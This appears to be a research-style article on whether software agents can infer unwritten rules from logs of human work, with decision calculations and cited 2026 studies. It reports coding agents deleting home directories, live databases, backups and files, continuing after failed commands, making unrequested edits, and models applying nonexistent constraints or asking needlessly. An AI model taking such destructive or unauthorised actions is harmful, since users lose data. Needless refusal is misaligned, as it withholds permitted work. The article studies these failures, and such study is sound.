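A closure is less conclusive for a false permission. If half the staff ignore the rule and only the two direct links are open, about 49% of people will delete the backups and the rest will move their videos. The model with the 1.4-minute penalty predicts that 93% will delete them. The test shows that the model is wrong and suggests that some people are unwilling to delete backups. But it doesn't show whether a rule or a strong dislike stops them, or whether the company disapproves of the 49% who do delete them.

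### What each error costs an agent

A false ban costs the user whatever the forbidden action would have saved. A false permission costs whatever the action destroys. Let D be the cost of holding back when there is no rule, L the loss from acting when there is one, and P the probability that there is a rule. If the agent can't ask, it should hold back when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × D, which means when

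P > D / (D + L)

Deleting the backups takes four minutes less than moving the videos, so D is 4. If the lost files would take 100 hours to recreate, L is 6,000 minutes, and the agent should not delete them unless the chance of a rule against it is below about 1 in 1,500. If the only alternative to moving the videos is a new drive that takes 60 minutes to buy and install, D is 54, and L is only 6 because the videos can be moved back in 6 minutes. The agent should then move them unless it is at least 90% sure of a ban. The agent could therefore be justified in refusing one action and taking the other based on the same logs. This calculation applies only while the agent is unsure whether there is a rule, because saving more time is no reason to break a rule it knows about.

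False bans still matter because they accumulate. The maze robot with false walls could not have done more than half its tasks, and a user whose assistant refuses that often will stop using it or switch off its safeguards.

Both errors can also reinforce themselves if the agent's own jobs enter the logs. An agent with a false ban never takes the action, so it becomes rarer in the logs. An agent with a false permission adds violations, which make the action look more normal. The user will probably notice the refusals and can correct them, but may not notice that a backup is missing until the original disk fails.

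## Do these methods carry over to software agents?

Researchers developed route-choice models and constraint inference methods on roads, grids and simulated robots, where six assumptions hold fairly well. All six hold less well for an agent that works with files, websites and a command line.

| Assumption | On roads | In software |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst knows where every action leads | Maps are nearly complete | A command's effects depend on settings, punctuation and other programs |
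| Each trip has a known destination | The trip ends there | The log shows where someone stopped, which may not be what they wanted |
| Costs add up along the route | True of time and tolls, awkward for slope | Many rules concern the order or number of steps |
| The state holds everything that matters | The last link and the time of day nearly suffice | One command can be harmless or disastrous, depending on facts no log contains |
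| There are many similar trips | Thousands of people drive the same streets | Every computer has its own files and folders |
| The learner has the demonstrators' abilities | A self-driving car moves much like any other car | An agent can edit thousands of files while a person opens one |

### A map of what commands do

The recursive logit needs a list of the links out of every junction. Websites come close to providing one, because each page displays its links. A command line accepts any text, so nobody can list all the options, and one character can change what a command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, excluding cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The shell, the program that runs typed commands, treats that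 character as the user's home directory unless it is marked as plain text. The agent didn't mark it, so the command deleted the home directory.

If an algorithm's map of what each action leads to is wrong, it can learn the right ban and still fail to prevent the harm. Suppose that uninstalling a certain program also deletes the backups it made, but the map omits this. From the disk logs, the algorithm infers that deleting the backups directly is off limits. It still allows uninstalling the program, because people often did so on computers where no program had made any backups. An agent could obey the learned ban, uninstall the program on a computer that does have backups, and destroy them.

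Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, discovered a link like this when an AI agent deleted his live database in 2026. The database held years of course data (Fortune, 2026). He expected to restore it from the previous night's backup, but Amazon's cloud service had deleted the backups along with the database. He said in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that this was completely new to him, although he teaches the tool the agent had used. Amazon had kept a hidden copy, which took 24 hours to recover.

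People who browse the web often have no map either. West and Leskovec (2012), in *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks*, studied more than 30,000 rounds of a game in which players get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Players mostly found efficient paths, but they tended to head first for an article with many links and then choose links by subject. The recursive logit assumes that travellers know what lies beyond every junction. An analyst who fitted it to these games could mistake the detour for a preference for well-connected articles, when the players probably went there because they couldn't see where the other links led.

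### Knowing what someone was trying to do

The Wikipedia game gives every player a target, so its records are unusually easy to interpret. A log of ordinary computer work shows the last thing someone did, but they may have finished, given up, or been doing a different job from the one the analyst has in mind.

Suppose that 30% of the disk logs come from people who were tidying their computers. They emptied the caches and uninstalled old programs, and would have done so even on a half-empty disk. Everyone else wanted to free up space, cared only about how long it took and didn't mind deleting backups. People then delete the backups in 46% of jobs, instead of the 66% we would see if everyone had wanted space. An analyst who assumes that everyone had the same aim will infer that people treat deleting backups as if it took 0.8 minutes longer than it does, though nobody minds doing it.

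Agents also pursue the wrong goal. Zhong and colleagues found that this happened in 76 of the 290 reports, for instance when the agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive or rename. An agent that had learned exactly what people try to avoid, and how strongly, could still make this mistake, because that knowledge only helps it choose how to reach a goal it has already identified correctly.

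### Rules about order and number

The rule "Copy the backups to another drive before you delete them" allows deletion only after copying. A fixed penalty on the delete link can't represent this rule, because the same action is allowed at one time and forbidden at another. A fixed ban on blue areas likewise can't represent a rule to stay out of them until after reaching a green one. A limit on the number of deletions has the same problem, because the hundredth deletion may be forbidden even though the first was allowed.

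In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) wrote rules like these as logical formulas about the sequence of an agent's tool calls, such as a rule that an agent must eventually close every file it opens. They tested seven language models on 12 kinds of task that required between 2 and 50 calls, and every model did worst on the rules about the overall order of calls. They then added a program that checked each call before it ran and blocked it with a warning if it broke a rule, though the agent could override the block by repeating the call. Compliance improved in five of the seven models. But checking calls before they run can't enforce the rule about closing files, because an agent breaks that rule only if its run ends with a file still open.

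Elkoussy and Perez generated their rules from reference solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could infer such rules from human logs. In principle, an analyst can make the costs add up again by adding the missing facts to the state. Each node of the four-route network becomes two, one with a copy of the backups and one without, and the ban applies only where there is no copy. But each added fact doubles the number of nodes. Ten yes-or-no facts turn four nodes into 4,096, so logs that provided 1,000 visits to each node would now average about one.

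### When the same command does something else

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team of three developers who let coding agents run commands without approval, on computers that could reach the company's live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables there. Both tables were temporary, and a developer had made them shortly before and meant to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing. But the company had no controls that would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one before the command ran. The case is anonymous and doesn't show how often this happens. If a log records such commands but not what was in the tables, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm will treat deleting tables as allowed.

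Grigorev lost his database because of a hidden change of this kind. He was using Terraform, a program that sets up servers and databases and keeps a file listing everything it manages. The command "terraform destroy" removes everything listed in that file. His new laptop didn't have the file, so the agent created duplicates of things that already existed. Grigorev told it to delete only the duplicates and leave the live site alone, so the user had already stated the rule, as with the Replit database. The agent then unpacked an archive from his old computer, which put the live site's file into the working folder. Grigorev didn't notice this change, so he agreed when the agent suggested "terraform destroy" as a quicker way to clean up. The same command would have spared the live site if the agent had run it before unpacking the archive.

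Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, measured how much such hidden facts matter using 108 offline reconstructions of 96 reported incidents. Nearly all had a matching control meant to differ only in the suspected hazard. Their reconstruction of the Replit deletion asks an agent to fix a bug in a small application. Running the project's tests rebuilds a table in the configured database, which is the live one, with 1,206 records, in the incident version and a temporary one in the control. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all the reconstructions, the five models tested caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs and at most 1% of control runs.

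Programmers are supposed to run the tests after fixing a bug, so logs of human work would often show them doing so. An analyst could learn that running the tests was dangerous in this project only by recording which database they used, and would need to suspect that the database mattered.

These agents often caused harm even when they had been told the rule. For each model, Wang and colleagues took the 7 to 11 reconstructions where it failed most often, with harm in 85% to 98% of runs. Where the reconstruction had a rule, repeating it in the user's message still resulted in harm in 67% to 80% of runs. They also tried following each tool output with a note that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would delete the live database. This reduced harm to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to at most 62% for the other models. With a neutral note of the same length, harm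 stayed at 83% or more. A ban inferred from logs would act more like the repeated rule than the hazard note, because the agent would still have to recognise that the ban covers running the tests.

### Too few similar jobs

The Borlänge study had 1,832 trips on one set of streets, but logs from 1,832 computers might share no folders except those that came with the operating system. An analyst therefore has to group actions before counting them, and the grouping largely determines which rules the algorithm can find. If "deletes a file" is one action, a single log of someone deleting an installer is enough for the algorithm to treat deleting the backups as allowed. If every file name counts separately, nearly every action is unique, and none has a predicted share large enough for its absence to suggest a rule.

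Harmful cases are just as varied. Wang and colleagues sorted 199 incidents by where the agent was working and what went wrong, which produced 38 classes, 14 of them with only one incident. Differences between the reconstructions explained 75% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, while differences between the models explained only 2%.

Researchers have built datasets for training agents by recording people using computers. *Mind2Web* (Deng et al., 2023) contains more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites, with the actions that workers took to complete them. Each record includes its task, which solves the problem of the unknown destination. But records of completed tasks leave out people who refused the task, or who stopped because the next step looked wrong. Workers on assigned websites also have little reason to be careful, since the accounts and files at risk usually belong to nobody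 they know.

### Options that no person had

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported the claim. It rests on that one post, which has since been removed. A person can also delete a large folder with one command, so the speed is less important than the new options it creates.

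Suppose the full disk also holds 40,000 photos, and saving each one at lower quality would free enough space. At half a minute per photo, this would take a person 333 hours, so nobody in the logs has done it. An agent could do it in one minute. If the agent has learned to leave the backups alone and otherwise weighs time as people do, it will degrade the photos in 84% of jobs. The users would lose the originals, and the logs contain no example of a person deciding against this.

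The algorithm's conclusion about the photos depends on whose abilities the analyst puts into the map. If the map uses the human time of 333 hours, the algorithm predicts that nobody would degrade the photos, so the absence of degraded photos from the logs is no evidence of a rule. If the map uses the agent's time of one minute, the algorithm predicts that 84% of people would degrade them. Since nobody did, a ban would raise the log-likelihood of 100 jobs by 183, and the algorithm would infer one. Most photo owners would be glad of that ban, but the algorithm would have inferred it only because people are slow. For the same reason, it would infer a ban on correcting the dates on 40,000 photos if that also freed space, even though the owner might welcome the corrections.

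People also have abilities that agents lack or don't use. Someone who moves files by hand can see the first one go wrong and stop. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened. A step that is safe for people who check the result may therefore be unsafe for an agent that doesn't. As with the clumsy and agile cars, a constraint learned from one won't fit the other.

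Recordings of agents would at least come from demonstrators with the right abilities, but agents do many things that nobody asked for, and constraint inference would treat these as permitted. According to *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks and created unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks.

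### A folder that was never created

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works by typing commands, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it tried to create a new folder and move the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. When a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat its name as a new name for the file. The first file then gets that name, and each later file replaces the one before it. Gupta reported losing all but one of his files this way, and attempts to undo the moves failed.

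Nobody had told the agent to keep the files, presumably because people who ask for a folder to be reorganised take it for granted that its contents will be kept. Could the missing rule have been inferred from logs of people doing the same job?

Suppose an analyst has logs of 10,000 such jobs. The logs contain many move commands, so an algorithm will correctly conclude that moving files is allowed. A narrower rule against moving several files to a folder that doesn't exist would have saved Gupta's files. People in the logs hardly ever do this, but they would avoid it even without a rule because it achieves nothing. The rule is therefore non-binding, like the one against reinstalling the operating system, and more logs of the same kind won't reveal it.

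The logs could still be useful in another way if they include the result of each command. Suppose creating a folder fails once in 1,000 jobs, so the logs contain ten failures. If all ten people tried again before moving anything, an agent could learn to do the same. But ten cases are weak evidence, because even if 26% of people would move the files without trying again, there is a 5% chance that none of those ten would. In a log without results, the same ten people would appear to have typed a command twice for no reason. People who use a file manager can see whether the folder has appeared, and their looking leaves no record in the log.

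Even a perfectly learned rule against moving files into missing folders wouldn't have stopped Gemini, because it assumed the folder existed without checking.

In another of the reconstructed incidents, checking didn't help either. The files were iCloud placeholders, which stand in for files whose contents are stored online. Wang and colleagues found that agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals, and the copies could pass the check the user had asked for. Two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, each lost the files in all three runs of this case, but never in the controls. A careful person moving files also copies, checks and then deletes, so an agent that followed human logs would do the same. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not make the mistake.

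Most of the harm in their catalogue had similarly ordinary causes. Of 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common harm was data loss. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in only seven.

Human logs would have been more useful in the case of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported in November 2026 that Claude had deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he later recovered from Dropbox. People presumably almost never delete whole documents when renumbering pages, but constraint inference would learn little from that, because deleting a document doesn't help to renumber its pages. An agent restricted to the kinds of action that people have used for the same job, however, would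 have had to stop and ask. It would also have to ask before trying any harmless shortcut that isn't in the logs, as with the safe set of Lindner and colleagues.

### Rules and permissions mined from software records

Software engineers have long tried to infer unwritten rules from the way programs behave, for example that a program which locks a file must later unlock it. They call this specification mining. Le Goues and Weimer (2009), in *Specification Mining with Few False Positives*, put the share of false rules from existing methods at 90% to 99%. Their own method gave less weight to code that programmers had copied, seldom tested or often rewritten, and 5% of its rules were false at its most cautious setting. An analyst could similarly give more weight to logs from careful people, but would need to know who they are.

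Security researchers face a similar problem when they try to infer access rules from records of past access. Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018), in *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs*, point out that these records cover only a small fraction of the requests people could make. Earlier methods tended to fill the gaps with rules that gave too many people access, and the usual statistical measures didn't reveal the error. These false permissions arise even when nobody in the log has broken a rule. One advantage of access records over the disk logs is that they can include requests the system refused.

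### Automata built from agents' records

The most recent work of this kind uses agents' records. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a small map, called a finite automaton, from each of 12 public datasets. They reduced every message to an activity, such as the name of the tool the agent used, and gave each activity its own state, plus one state for the start. They linked two states if one activity directly followed the other in the records, and dropped links that occurred only once unless a state had no other way out. The resulting maps have between 7 and 43 states.

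These maps describe the order of agents' actions well. On new records from the same datasets, an average of at least 99.7% of an agent's steps followed the map. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the steps of real records, the automata rejected at least 99.9% of the results. They also calculated how many records the method needs. For a coding agent with 51 links, each used in at least 1% of runs, 693 runs give a 95% chance of seeing every link. If some permitted links occur in only one run in 10,000, the same formula gives about 69,000 runs.

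But whether an agent stayed on the map did not predict whether it succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every failed run looks worse than every successful one, the share of steps on the map scored about 0.50. The automaton had learned from records of both failed and successful runs, so it included the paths of both. More detailed features, such as how unusual each step was and how often errors occurred in each state, scored up to 0.94, and 0.89 on a dataset whose runs are labeled safe or unsafe. To use those features, however, Cho and colleagues had to train a classifier on runs whose outcomes they already knew.

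An automaton built from the disk logs would have the same problem with grouping. It would accept deleting the backups if all deletions were grouped into one "delete" activity, and it would reject everything that people happened not to do if every action were a separate activity.

An automaton can also reflect an agent's tools rather than a rule. Cho and colleagues found that one automaton built from the runs of four language models fitted each model perfectly, and they concluded that the tools, tasks and prompts shape these automata more than the model does. An action could therefore be missing from the automaton because nobody gave the agents a tool for it, just as deleting the backups could be missing from the disk logs because a password prevented it.

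Cho and colleagues used their automata to predict agents' next steps and failures, and Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues built similar ones in *ATLAS* (2026) to explain an agent's strategy. Neither team tried to infer what agents or people must not do. To do that for the disk assistant, someone would have to estimate from human records how much effort each action takes, and then look for actions whose absence from the records can't be explained by that effort. None of the work on web browsing, program rules, access records or automata described here combines those two steps.

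## What other evidence could show that an action is forbidden?

To turn logs into a probability that an action is banned, we need a *prior*, the probability we would have given the ban before seeing them. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of a ban after the logs = odds before × (probability of the logs with a ban / probability of the logs without one)

For 100 trips through the four-route network, this ratio was about 3.4 when nobody used the 6-minute route and about 11,000 when nobody used the 4-minute route.

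| Probability of a ban before the logs | After 100 trips without the 6-minute route | After 100 trips without the 4-minute route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 53% |
| 1% | 3% | 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 77% | 99.99% |

For the 6-minute route, the conclusion about a ban depends mostly on the prior. Raising the probability of a ban from 1% to 99% would take about 760 trips in which nobody used the route, or about 92,000 if people would use it only once in 10,000 trips when it was allowed.

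The last column is too optimistic because it ignores other reasons for avoiding the 4-minute route. Suppose we start with a 1% chance that a rule forbids deleting old installers, a 4% chance that people don't know how to delete them, a 5% chance that people dislike deleting them as much as 10 extra minutes of work, and a 90% chance that nothing stops them. After 100 trips without the 4-minute route, the chance that nothing stops them falls below 0.1%. But the chance of a rule rises only to 10%, while the chances of the other two explanations rise to 40% and 50%. We need another kind of evidence to separate these three explanations.

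### Evidence from outside the logs

The table shows which of the five explanations for a missing action each source could exclude.

| Evidence | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule against the action | Nothing, but the agent no longer needs to know why people avoid the action | Whether the rule is current and covers this case |
| A survey in which people would take the action if it were allowed | A strong dislike | Whether they would do what they say |
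| A toll or closure after which people still avoid the action | A better alternative, and any dislike smaller than the added cost | A rule, a stronger dislike, ignorance or inability, a gap in the record |
| A refusal or correction | Ignorance of the action, and a gap in the record | Whether the objection is a rule or a personal dislike, unless the person gives a reason |
| A direct question | Every explanation except the true one, if the person knows the answer | A careless or mistaken answer |

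The absence of a written rule is also evidence that an action is allowed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has a rule against running installers. If the company writes down 80% of its rules, finding nothing about installers in the handbook reduces that chance to about 2%. If it writes down only 10% of them, the chance falls only to about 9%.

Agents rely heavily on written limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested requests such as tidying a folder that contains some junk and an old settings file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. They ran the agent Claude Code with three different models on 76 hand-picked scenarios, with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. Depending on the model, the agent took an unauthorised action in 0% to 3.9% of runs with the paragraph and 15.8% to 21.1% without it. The effect may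 be much smaller in general, because for one of the models it shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set where other features of the scenarios also varied.

Transport researchers also run *stated-preference* surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical routes. Because researchers set the options, they can ask about choices that no log could contain, such as whether people would delete the backups if no rule protected them and the only alternative took an hour. However, people don't always do what they say. Brownstone and Small (2005), in *Valuing Time and Reliability*, compared the two kinds of evidence for toll lanes in southern California. Commuters' actual choices implied that they valued an hour saved on the way to work at $20 to $40, while their answers to hypothetical questions implied less than half as much. If a survey about the disk job understated the value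 of time by half but was otherwise accurate, an action that people would spend 5 extra minutes to avoid would look like one they would spend 10 to avoid.

Tolls and closures change which routes people choose, and because a city usually sets the date, researchers can compare the same people before and after. Suppose deleting the backups is allowed, but people dislike it as much as 5 extra minutes. They will then delete them in 1.3% of jobs, so ten jobs without a deletion are almost no evidence that deletion is forbidden. If a fault adds 5 minutes to every other route, they will delete the backups in 66% of jobs, and the chance of ten jobs without a deletion falls to about 1 in 45,000.

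A closure can also show that people didn't know about an option. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied London commuters before and after an Underground strike in 2014. About one in 20 of those affected kept their new route when the strike ended, although they could have used it all along. On roads, a toll also affects drivers who don't pay it, because the diverted traffic slows other streets. Tran and colleagues therefore say that analysts need to model congestion as well as individual choice.

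Refusals and corrections are rarer than ordinary trips but much more informative. Suppose a manager notices half of all deletions, and objects to 90% of the forbidden ones they notice and 5% of the permitted ones. An objection then multiplies the odds that deletion is forbidden by 18. A deletion that draws no objection divides those odds by only about 1.8, so an agent should not treat a lack of complaints as permission.

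### Learning constraints from what users say

A correction in words often names the rule, but an agent can misunderstand it. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, propose an algorithm, TRACE, that tests a constraint before enforcing it. If a user rejects a film and says they wanted something from the 90s, TRACE adds "from the 1990s" to a list of candidates. It then suggests several films that satisfy this candidate and every constraint it has already accepted. If the user's feedback contradicts any of those constraints, TRACE drops the candidate. If the candidate passes a set number of tests, TRACE accepts and enforces it. A reply such as "I wanted a comedy" doesn't count against the candidate, because it only reveals another requirement.

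One version, TRACE-F, uses feedback only to detect contradictions and picks candidates at random. The other, TRACE-I, also uses the constraints that users name. Li and colleagues proved how many candidates each version needs to test to find a set of constraints that guarantees everything the user requires, with probability at least 1 − δ. If there are H candidates and K true constraints, the numbers are

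TRACE-F: H ln(2K/δ)

TRACE-I: (64/p)(K + ln(4/δ))

Here p is the lowest probability that informative feedback reveals a true constraint the algorithm hasn't found yet. Each candidate needs ln(2N/δ)/q tests, where N is the number of candidates and q is the lowest probability that one test exposes a wrong candidate.

For example, if 3 of 1,000 candidate constraints are true, with δ = 0.05, p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the guaranteed worst-case limits are 4,788 candidates and about 120,000 tests for TRACE-F, and 591 candidates and about 12,400 tests for TRACE-I. With only 60 candidates, TRACE-F's limit falls to 288, so the formulas no longer favour TRACE-I. But in a code-guessing game with 60 candidates, TRACE-I tested 18 on average and succeeded in 99% of games, while TRACE-F tested 51 and succeeded in 74%.

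The guarantees assume that the true constraints are on the list of candidates and that feedback never contradicts a set of constraints that still allows a best solution. The guarantee for TRACE-I also assumes that the algorithm never extracts a false constraint from feedback, and that every false candidate would exclude all the best solutions. A false ban on moving videos could break this last assumption. If the user is equally happy for the agent to uninstall programs, every plan that respects the ban will please them, so their feedback will never contradict it. TRACE could therefore accept the ban, which would matter only later, when no programs are left to uninstall.

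In the film task, TRACE-I and the competing methods all received the constraints that users named. With a limit of 20 suggestions, TRACE-I succeeded in 73% of cases, compared with at most 42% for the prompting methods. With a limit of 60, the figures were 86% and 48%. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the named constraints with wrong ones, TRACE-I still succeeded in 60% of cases, compared with 8% for the best method that accepted constraints without testing them. This robustness depends on recognising contradictions reliably. When a language model replaced the rule-based contradiction detector in TRACE-F, the share of runs that found an acceptable film at any point fell from 57% to 21%.

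A film recommender can learn from complaints because a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of the user's time, but an agent can't delete backups to find out whether they are protected. It would have to show the user its plans before carrying them out. Li and colleagues tried something similar with travel plans, using automatic checks in place of a user. With one language model writing the plans, TRACE-I accepted all the required constraints in 84% of cases, but the final plan passed every check in only 16%, so the model usually failed to write a plan that met the constraints even when it had the right ones. With a stronger model, the figures were 86% and 90%.

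### What language models already know

A language model's training data includes a great deal about backups, so its general knowledge could supply the prior. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter included 56 scenarios about irreversible harm, such as deleting files or sending them to the wrong person. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on these, passing 50%. They also found that in runs that met only some of the requirements, agents often acted without looking for facts they could have checked, so some failures came from skipping those checks rather than from a lack of knowledge.

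Tests like this can also reward a model for always being cautious. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question that many chatbots get wrong: should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. A model that always recommends driving would get this right, but it would also tell someone to drive there to buy a gift card. The researchers therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by only a few words, such as "couch" and "lamp", so that a practical constraint applies in only one version.

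If a model acts on the constraint in its answer, we should multiply our odds that the constraint applies by how often the model does so when the constraint applies, divided by how often it does so when the constraint doesn't.

| | Acts on the constraint when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 6 |
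| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 2 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 10 |

A factor of 3 is about as informative as 100 trips without the 6-minute route. That is useful for actions so rare that logs contain little evidence about them, but it is weak evidence for a rule that was unlikely to begin with. The factors may differ for prohibitions, because these scenarios test practical requirements, such as having the car with you. The factors also come from models available in July 2026, and newer models may do better.

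All ten models in the study applied constraints that did not exist more often than they missed real ones. Asking them to reason more carefully clearly improved their ability to tell whether a constraint was present in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and model. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions its goal required, it applied nonexistent constraints 4.9 percentage points more often and was no better at noticing real ones.

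### How often agents ask

An agent that is unsure about a rule can ask the user, but models released in early 2026 often didn't. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave four models 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions in the information. The models could ask a simulated human questions. When given all the information, they solved 67% to 91% of tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 1% to 39%, and their questions resolved only 14% to 61% of the gaps. The benchmark overstates how much not asking hurts performance, because its designers kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve by guessing.

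The timing of a question also matters. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it saw only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start may miss an important one, such as whether it can delete a folder, because it may not yet know that the folder holds backups.

Agents often carry on even after finding a problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to refuse or ask. The models acted correctly in 80.6% of the safe versions but held back in only 59.1% of the others. They were no better at holding back when the task would change something, for example by deleting a file, than when it only required a report. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions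 for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already seen it and went ahead anyway.

Later models sometimes intervene when they don't need to. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as choosing an apartment for a group when one person's preference is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that person prefers, the model should choose it without asking. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of 4,320 problems, but 303 of its 321 errors were on problems where it should have acted, as were 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors. The wording of the prompt explains part of this. On a related set of paired problems, stating exactly what the answer should contain raised the share of pairs that GPT-6-Astra got entirely right from 76.7% to 98.3%.

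Telling a model to ask when it is unsure may not be enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The software around the model can have a larger effect. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a program designed to ask before continuing. Across the models tested, OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

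### Whether to block the action or ask

An agent may be able to ask the user instead of acting or holding back. As before, P is the probability of a rule, L is the loss from breaking it, and D is the loss from holding back needlessly. The expected loss is P × L from acting and (1 − P) × D from holding back. The loss from asking is Q, which covers the user's time and the delay. The agent should ask when Q is the smallest of these three losses.

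Suppose asking takes 5 minutes and losing the backups would be as bad as losing 6,000 minutes. If the agent can move the videos instead, which takes only 4 minutes longer than deleting the backups, asking is never worthwhile. Moving the videos is acceptable whether or not a rule protects the backups, so the agent can do that without finding out, as with the apartment. If the only alternative is to spend an hour buying and installing a new drive, D rises to 58 minutes, and the agent should ask whenever the chance of a rule is between about 1 in 1,200 and 91%. The agent then only needs to use the logs and the prior to place the probability in this wide range, which is much easier than establishing that there is a rule.

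*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which an agent asks only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and help it use its tools better. If the agent records the answer, it can also use it in later jobs. When the same doubt would have come up in ten jobs, the time spent asking averages half a minute per job, so asking can be worthwhile even when the videos are available.

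The calculation assumes that the user gives the right answer. Alexey Grigorev approved the command that deleted his database because he didn't know the command now covered the live site. He would have approved "May I run this command?" too, but "This will delete the live database and its backups. Should I continue?" would probably have stopped him. If nobody is available to answer, the inferred rule should block the deletion until someone is.
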